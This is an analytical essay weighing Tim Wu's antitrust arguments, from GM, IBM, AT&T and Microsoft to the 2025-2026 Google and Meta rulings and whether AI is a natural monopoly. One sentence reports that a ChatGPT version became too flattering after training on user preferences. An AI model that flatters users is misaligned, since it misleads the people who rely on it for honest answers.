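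Wu's account of GM offers a partial defence. Courts rarely find a monopoly where a company has less than about 70 per cent of the market, and GM had 55 per cent. If that is why the department held back, its decision did not depend on how fast the car industry was likely to grow. However, nobody knows the real reason, and Wu lists several possible ones.

Cars are still Wu's best evidence for forced rivalry, because Romney made his prediction before the American carmakers declined. When foreign models had 1 per cent of the US market, he told Congress that the big American carmakers were neglecting small cars. The domestic makers' share of car and truck sales fell from 94 per cent in 1961 to less than half by 2008.

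Even so, GM is a poor example of a company that antitrust left alone. In *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* (2024), Richard Langlois, an economist at the University of Connecticut, describes it as the target of antitrust suits throughout the twentieth century. In 1965 GM merged the body and assembly plants of its separate car divisions, which moved control to head office. Langlois argues that GM did this partly to make itself harder to break up. Wu blames creeping centralization for the failure of the Chevrolet Vega, the small car GM built to compete with imports. The threat of antitrust action may therefore have contributed to a failure that Wu attributes to a lack of antitrust enforcement.

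Wu considers Boeing a disappointment because its shares have lagged the market since the 1970s and no American challenger has emerged. But Sandberg and ITIF are asking whether American firms can hold their place in the world, and Boeing is still one of the two main sellers of airliners. Wu concedes that without government help, subsidized Airbus might have taken the whole market. He replies that this may justify the aid but not the 1997 merger.

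### What displaced IBM and Microsoft

The famous cases are just as hard to interpret, because their value depends on what would have happened without them. Wu believes dominant firms held back because they feared the government, an effect he describes with a borrowed phrase, "the policeman at the elbow." Langlois responds to Wu by name, arguing that competition would have displaced these firms anyway.

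Until the late 1960s IBM included software in the price of its computers. After its lawyers warned that this would bring an antitrust suit, IBM began to charge for software separately, and an independent software industry grew up. Langlois accepts that the threat of a suit sped up the change. But rivals were already selling cheaper equipment that worked with IBM's software, so IBM needed a way to charge the rivals' customers for that software. Watts Humphrey, a senior IBM engineer, recalled that management had both motives. Wu and Langlois therefore disagree about timing, and neither can say how many years earlier the change came because of the threat.

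Wu and Langlois disagree more about the personal computer. IBM bought the processor for its 1981 model from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and it did not demand exclusive rights to either, so other companies could build compatible machines. By 1986 they were selling more than half of the machines of this type. Wu thinks that fear of antitrust probably explains IBM's restraint. Langlois replies that IBM didn't expect the machine to matter. IBM was so unworried about Intel's power that it bought 12 per cent of the company in 1982 to keep it afloat.

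Langlois adds that the PC appeared just as IBM was defeating the government. The timing gives his argument little support, because IBM chose its suppliers and launched the machine in August 1981, while the case was still open. The Justice Department dropped the suit the following January. His evidence from 1987 is stronger. That year, long after the suit ended, IBM brought out a new line with a proprietary design, and buyers stayed away. By then, though, the makers of compatible machines were well established.

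Wu partly concedes the point, writing that on another reading IBM was "too stupid to recognize the value" of what it had. But he also reports that IBM considered buying Microsoft and the disk-drive maker Seagate while both were small, and that its lawyers discouraged the purchases because they feared antitrust trouble. Langlois doesn't discuss this. If Wu's account is right, it is the best evidence that the lawsuit changed the industry, because buying Microsoft would have ended its independence whether or not IBM understood the PC.

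Langlois says that deregulation mattered more than antitrust in the AT&T breakup. New long-distance companies such as MCI were already challenging the monopoly, and AT&T wanted to escape an earlier settlement that kept it out of computing. Wu's own history also gives a large role to the telecommunications regulator, which limited AT&T's involvement in online services. Telecommunications is therefore better evidence for opening up a network than for antitrust suits.

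The most recent of the old cases is the government's 1998 suit against Microsoft. Wu credits it with deterring Microsoft from stifling companies that reached their users through a web browser, including Google. Langlois points out that Microsoft beat its browser rival Netscape despite the suit. Microsoft then handed its browser to managers who treated it as an accessory to Windows, and Google later overtook it. ITIF adds that the settlement won final approval only in June 2004, when Facebook already existed and Google was about to go public.

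ITIF's date doesn't address Wu's argument that the suit and the oversight affected Microsoft's behaviour from the start. Langlois agrees that Bill Gates thought antitrust influenced everything the company did afterwards. Langlois explains convincingly why Microsoft handled the internet badly, but he can't show that Microsoft would have left Google alone if it hadn't been worried about antitrust.

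### Who gained when monopolists shared their patents

There is firmer evidence on the narrower question of what happens when a monopolist has to share its inventions. A 1956 settlement let AT&T keep both its monopoly and Western Electric but made it license its existing patents, about 8,600 in all, without charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on these patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. It found a lasting increase in inventions that built on AT&T's patents, but only outside telecommunications. A 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues put the overall increase at 17 per cent and traced it mainly to young and small companies.

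This is stronger evidence than anything in Wu's four histories, because the matched patents show roughly what would have happened without the settlement. It also counts against Langlois's claim that the settlement only formalized what AT&T already did. Langlois notes that 35 firms had paid $25,000 each to attend a Bell Labs symposium on the transistor in 1952. He may be right about the transistor, but if nothing had changed for AT&T's other patents, the researchers would have found little difference between them and the matched patents.

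The lack of any gain in telecommunications probably supports Wu's argument for breakups over milder remedies, although the study didn't examine a breakup. AT&T's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a newcomer that could use the patents for free had few customers.

The Xerox case supports the China argument much better. In 1975 the FTC made Xerox, which had a monopoly in plain-paper copiers, license its patents at home and abroad. Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, found that other firms then patented more, but that Japanese companies, which began to develop small desktop copiers, accounted for the increase. ProMarket reports about 160 extra US patent applications a year and notes that American consumers benefited from the new machines. The remedy therefore worked as antitrust, but foreign producers gained most of the advantage.

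Wu acknowledges that free licensing could help foreign competitors, and that blocking a merger could deny two steelmakers the scale they need to compete abroad. But he presents both as possibilities, and he cites the Xerox order as a success without saying which companies did the innovating. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026) reports Mamrak's conclusion that licensing works when patents are the main barrier and entrants are well placed to use them. Those entrants were Japanese in 1975, and in some industries today they would be Chinese.

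ITIF's account of the RCA case, another of its examples, is less reliable. It says that the government forced the electronics company to give away its patents and that Japan benefited. According to Langlois, the 1958 settlement made the patents free only to American firms. RCA could still collect royalties abroad, so it sold licences aggressively there, and as many as 82 Japanese companies were paying for them. The settlement still helped Japan, because it gave RCA a reason to license its technology there.

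The RCA, Xerox and transistor cases all involved patent licensing, which is a conduct remedy. A breakup need not transfer any technology to a foreign rival, so these cases are weak evidence about Wu's preferred remedy. The 1984 breakup of AT&T is more relevant. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that American inventors' telecommunications patents rose by 19 per cent afterwards, because of companies unconnected with AT&T. AT&T's successor companies patented less, but they produced as many top inventions as before.

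This weakens ITIF's claim that the breakup damaged American research but leaves open its claim about manufacturing, since patents don't show who sells the equipment. Langlois reports that the local telephone companies began buying from outside suppliers once they were free to, which destroyed AT&T's main source of profit. Watzinger and Schnitzer themselves warn in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) that breakups can be enormously costly, that evidence on them is scarce, and that a court should order one only if no less costly remedy would achieve the same benefits.

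The law could also respond to China without sparing large American firms. *Revisiting Antitrust in the Age of Great-Powers Competition* regards the decline of Bell Labs as a loss, but it proposes changes to antitrust analysis and keeps exemptions for national security cases. Courts would count foreign rivals that could easily enter a market when measuring a company's share of it. They would also make it easier to sue state-backed firms that sell below cost. Plaintiffs must currently show that such a firm could expect to recover its losses later through higher prices, which a state-backed firm may never need to do. Counting foreign rivals would help some American defendants, but only those whose customers could realistically switch to a Chinese supplier.

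## 2025 and 2026: can new firms challenge the leaders in AI?

Critics who doubt that lawsuits displaced IBM or Microsoft also doubt that AI needs such lawsuits. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre that tends to oppose tougher antitrust enforcement, says that lasting market power in AI is still "elusive" after several years of investigations. ICLE's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* names OpenAI as the most visible company in consumer AI and says Anthropic appears to lead among business customers. On this view, the market has not tipped toward Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple or Microsoft. According to the Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong*, the economist Jason Furman also calls AI companies fiercely competitive, citing easy switching and falling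 costs.

### How easy entry would have to be

These critics are describing a contestable market, but AI does not fit the term's strict meaning. The economist William Baumol and his co-authors developed the theory in the early 1980s. They showed that even a monopolist has to charge a competitive price if a newcomer can enter with the same costs, undercut the monopolist, and leave without a loss when the monopolist responds. An airline with a spare plane comes close to being such a newcomer, because it can try a new route for a few months and then move the plane to another.

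A company that trains an AI model cannot get its money back that way. Suppose a newcomer spends $1 billion on training, and the established firm responds by cutting its price to the cost of running its model. The newcomer has to match that price, so it never recovers the billion. A newcomer that expects this may stay out, and the established firm can then keep its prices high until a rival arrives.

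The critics' looser claim is that rivals do arrive and nobody stays ahead for long. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) name four companies that have plausibly had the best model at some point in the past two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The lead continued to change in the autumn of 2026. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, although only selected users had access to the model. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI again held the top two places.

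This is good evidence that the leading companies compete with each other, but weaker evidence that new firms can join them. The same few companies keep trading places, and the youngest of the four, xAI, was founded in 2023.

### Wu's case for keeping the platforms out

Wu agrees with his critics that AI could unseat the large technology companies. In Boardroom's interview *Tim Wu on ‘The Age of Extraction’*, he says it could "actually destroy the power of the tech platforms". Kim reports that Wu discusses in the ninth chapter of the book whether AI will do this or strengthen the platforms instead, and Wu told Boardroom that the answer "remains to be seen". He disagrees with his critics about whether the challengers will survive without government intervention. He says Google has spent about 13 years building its AI capabilities, partly so that AI would not replace it. In the podcast with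 Turner Lee, Wu said he worries most that the platforms will buy off the challengers.

He therefore wants a rule that nobody may buy the AI companies. He also told Boardroom that "what we want is a fight" and that, if he could redo the Google case, he would keep Google out of AI and split off its AI assets.

The ban on purchases follows from his fear. Keeping Google out is harder to reconcile with wanting competition, since Google is one of the few companies that can still become the leader. A split would preserve the rivalry only if Google's AI business could pay for its own research and computing, and Wu doesn't say how it would. Google also designs its own AI chips, which Goldstein and Salib describe as a challenge to Nvidia's near-monopoly. Separating the chips from the laboratory that uses them might weaken that challenge too.

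Wu also worries that users will become too attached to leave. He told Cox that companies have an obvious business reason to design AI that people treat as a friend or lover, and that the law might eventually have to address emotional manipulation. Such attachment would undermine Furman's point about easy switching, at least for companion chatbots, but it matters much less for a business that buys AI to write software. Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, note that some people prefer the personality of Anthropic's Claude to ChatGPT's, and argue that such differences leave room for several companies. Both effects are possible at once, because a chatbot that people like for its personality can survive against a better rival and also charge its users more.

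### Did the lawsuit hold Gemini back?

The court in the Google search case found that Google had preserved its monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others for a favoured position. These payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021. In a New York Times essay in 2025, shortly before the judge ruled on remedies, Wu argued that Google would "surely" have tried to buy the same position for its chatbot, Gemini, if the government had not been watching. As evidence he cited Apple's choice of ChatGPT for the iPhone and officials at Perplexity, an AI start-up, who had noticed more openness since Google came under pressure.

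M.G. Siegler, a former partner at Google's venture fund, answered Wu's essay almost line by line in *Google Lost a Search Antitrust Case. Will Gemini Take the Blame?* He argues that Google was slow to turn its own researchers' invention into a product, and OpenAI did so first. He says Apple's executives described ChatGPT as the leading product at the time, and the testimony Wu relies on never linked Apple's choice of ChatGPT to Google's payments. He also thinks AI was already disrupting search, so the market was providing the competition the court was meant to restore.

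Siegler's first point explains why OpenAI launched first, which Wu was not disputing. Wu was asking why Google didn't then use its money to catch up. But a Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had been paying Samsung since January to install Gemini on Samsung phones. The lawsuit may have made such deals smaller or less exclusive, but it did not stop them. Apple is an even weaker example now, because in January 2026 it announced with Google that Gemini would support a new version of its voice assistant, Siri. Apple's choice fits Siegler's explanation better than Wu's, since Google was still under the same scrutiny.

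Siegler accepts part of Wu's case. He thinks Google should no longer be able to use money to shut out competitors, and he wonders whether it might later use its control of distribution to corner the AI market.

### Three cases and no breakup

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He reasoned that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been for decades. He let Google keep paying for placement but banned exclusive contracts for both search and Gemini, and he ordered it to share some search data with competitors.

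Siegler had objected that AI was not on trial, but Mehta's inclusion of Gemini supports Wu's view that a search remedy should also protect competition in AI. However, Mehta also treated the AI challengers as a reason for restraint, which is the critics' argument. Two months later, Wu complained that Mehta "could not bring himself" to impose a strong remedy, but did not respond to Mehta's reason.

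That complaint came in an essay, reprinted by DT Next as *The bad reasoning in the Meta antitrust ruling*, about a second defeat. The FTC had sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case, finding that Meta did not have a monopoly in personal social networking because it competed with services such as TikTok and YouTube. Wu called this "clearly wrong on the merits". He argued that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when it bought the two companies. He also said Meta probably has one now, since it has kept its users while showing them more advertisements and weakening their privacy.

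In *Failing to Realize Why Modern Antitrust Keeps Failing*, Siegler replied that regulators had reviewed both deals and allowed them, and that many people had mocked the price of Instagram. He thinks Wu wants to punish Meta because the purchases turned out well.

Wu's point about dates is stronger as policy than as law. The FTC sued under a provision that covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, which is why Boasberg looked at the present. But the result rewards delay, because a company that unlawfully buys a young rival can go unpunished if the market has changed by the time of the trial. This problem will probably be worse in AI, which changes faster than social media did. Baer and Wheeler, in *Too little, too late*, also argue that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets. Siegler draws a similar lesson from the delay and says that Wu should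 campaign for new laws instead of defending old ones. Wu's ban on buying AI companies would be such a law, and it would avoid the question of dates by stopping purchases before they happen.

The third case concerned the technology that Google uses to sell advertising on other companies' websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had an illegal monopoly there too, but in 2026 she chose to have a monitor supervise the company rather than order a breakup. In Hendrix (2026), *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, Barry Lynn, director of the Open Markets Institute, accused both Google judges of cowardice. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University instead blamed the government's lawyers for not bringing in enough engineers to disprove Google's claim that separating its systems was next to impossible. Google made that claim even though it was advertising how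 well Gemini rewrites software.

Kshirsagar's explanation is more useful to Wu because it identifies something enforcers could do better next time. It also shows a gap in Wu's case for breakups. He has argued that breakups need less supervision than other remedies, but a court won't order one unless it believes the company can be separated. Wu does not appear to have published a response to the advertising decision.

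Lynn also made a claim similar to Wu's about Gemini. He thinks the lawsuits stopped Google from making a series of disruptive acquisitions, even though neither judge broke up the company. He named none of these acquisitions, so his claim is as hard to check as Wu's.

In January 2026, Google appealed the search decision and the FTC appealed the Meta decision. The Justice Department challenged the search remedies the following month.

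### Why AI may not be a natural monopoly

Even if several companies compete today, the cost of training could eventually leave only one. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has features of a natural monopoly, and Goldstein and Salib wrote their essay mainly to answer them. Economists write the condition for a natural monopoly, that one firm is cheaper than two, as

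C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂),

where C is the cost of producing a given quantity and Q₁ and Q₂ are the two firms' shares of the output. Training is expensive and answering a question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as a company serves more people.

Goldstein and Salib first argue that training costs are small compared with the market. In their example, training costs $1 billion, running the model costs $5 billion, and revenue exceeds $10 billion. One firm could serve everyone for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion because each has to train a model. The market therefore still meets the definition of a natural monopoly, but a second firm wastes only $1 billion, and the benefits of competition could easily be worth more than that.

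They also compare AI with a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory is full, a second firm may be able to build another factory as cheaply as the first firm could. This comparison does not work well for AI because a company that runs out of capacity can copy its existing model onto more computers, while a newcomer has to train its own model or use one that someone else has released.

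Their best argument is that a follower can catch up cheaply within six months. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so matching a $1 billion model would cost about $595 million after six months and $125 million after two years. This decline alone does not justify their claim, which also depends on the fact that large increases in computing improve a model only slightly. If the error rate falls with the 0.05 power of computing, which is close to what early research found, a follower that uses a tenth of the computing makes about 12 per cent more errors. A company that accepts this slightly worse model would spend about $60 million after six months.

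Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better one, V3, for just over $5 million, and it let anyone copy it. DeepSeek's figure leaves out research done before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too, which makes the comparison fair. But a newcomer also has to pay for research, so comparing training costs with revenue, as they do, makes entry look easier than it is. They acknowledge that the leading AI companies lose a lot of money and attribute this mainly to research and growth.

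Providers of open models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta, limit what the leaders can charge for anything a six-month-old model can do. The leaders can still charge high prices for work that only the newest models can do. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but they don't estimate how much of the leaders' revenue comes from such work. If most customers want the best model available, the followers will restrain prices much less than the training costs suggest.

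Narechania also argued that a popular product collects more data from its users, which improves it and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib answer that AI companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems, and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Companies therefore compete to build good practice problems, and conversations with users matter much less. Too much training on what users like can do harm, as OpenAI found when one version of ChatGPT became too flattering. Goldstein and Salib concede that data from people could matter again if AI has to learn physical trades, such as an electrician's work, by guiding a person through the job.

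Even if AI did become a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would do "nothing, at least for now". They argue that temporary profits reward a company for inventing something, and that competition from followers soon erodes those profits. They mainly oppose the kind of regulation used for electricity companies, in which the state accepts a single supplier and controls its prices. Their argument counts against the caps Wu wants on what platforms may charge, if he would apply them to AI, but not against a ban on mergers between AI companies, since it relies on there being several rivals. Wu does not appear to have answered it, or to have said whether cheap Chinese models provide the competition he wants.

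### The companies that supply the challengers

Narechania and Sitaraman's case is stronger for chips and cloud computing, the rented data centres on which most AI runs. Goldstein and Salib agree that these markets look much more concentrated than the market for models. They mention ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC, which makes the chips. Their main analysis leaves out these markets and the effects of one company operating at several levels of the industry. They also admit that a powerful supplier could capture the gains that competition between AI companies would otherwise pass on to the public.

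For Wu, this omission is serious because several of the suppliers are large companies he wants to restrain. Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy the investors' cloud services, according to Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*. Goldstein and Salib themselves cite a report that Amazon and Nvidia joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026. They reply that new companies always get their capital from earlier successes, that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to its investors, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate.

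This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the challengers are not independent. It is weaker evidence that others could follow them, since few start-ups can raise that much money. The investments also reveal a gap in Wu's proposal. He would stop anyone from buying an AI company, but he hasn't said whether a large minority stake or a cloud contract would count as buying one. Banning such deals would cut off much of the money that made OpenAI and Anthropic serious challengers, while allowing them would let the platforms gain influence without a purchase.

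The challengers may also become the next platforms. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes the market for general-purpose models as an oligopoly of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, even though their products are hard to tell apart. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, point out that start-ups build products on these models, and the model companies then sell competing products. They propose barring model companies from giving such start-ups worse prices, speed or quality to hold them back.

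That proposal is close to the neutrality rules Wu wants for Amazon, and his own theory explains why it might be necessary. He holds that platforms are generous until their users cannot leave, and he told Boardroom that ChatGPT showed few advertisements so far. Yet his proposals for AI almost all aim to protect new companies from old ones, and he has said little about what should happen if OpenAI or Anthropic becomes dominant.

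Wu's ban on purchases would be tested most if investors stopped funding the AI race. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) compares the danger to the railroads and warns that dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first. The ban would prevent these takeovers, but it could also leave a failing AI company with no buyer, and its closure would remove a competitor just as a takeover would. American merger law makes a narrow exception for failing firms that have no other acceptable buyer, but Wu has not said whether his rule would keep that exception.
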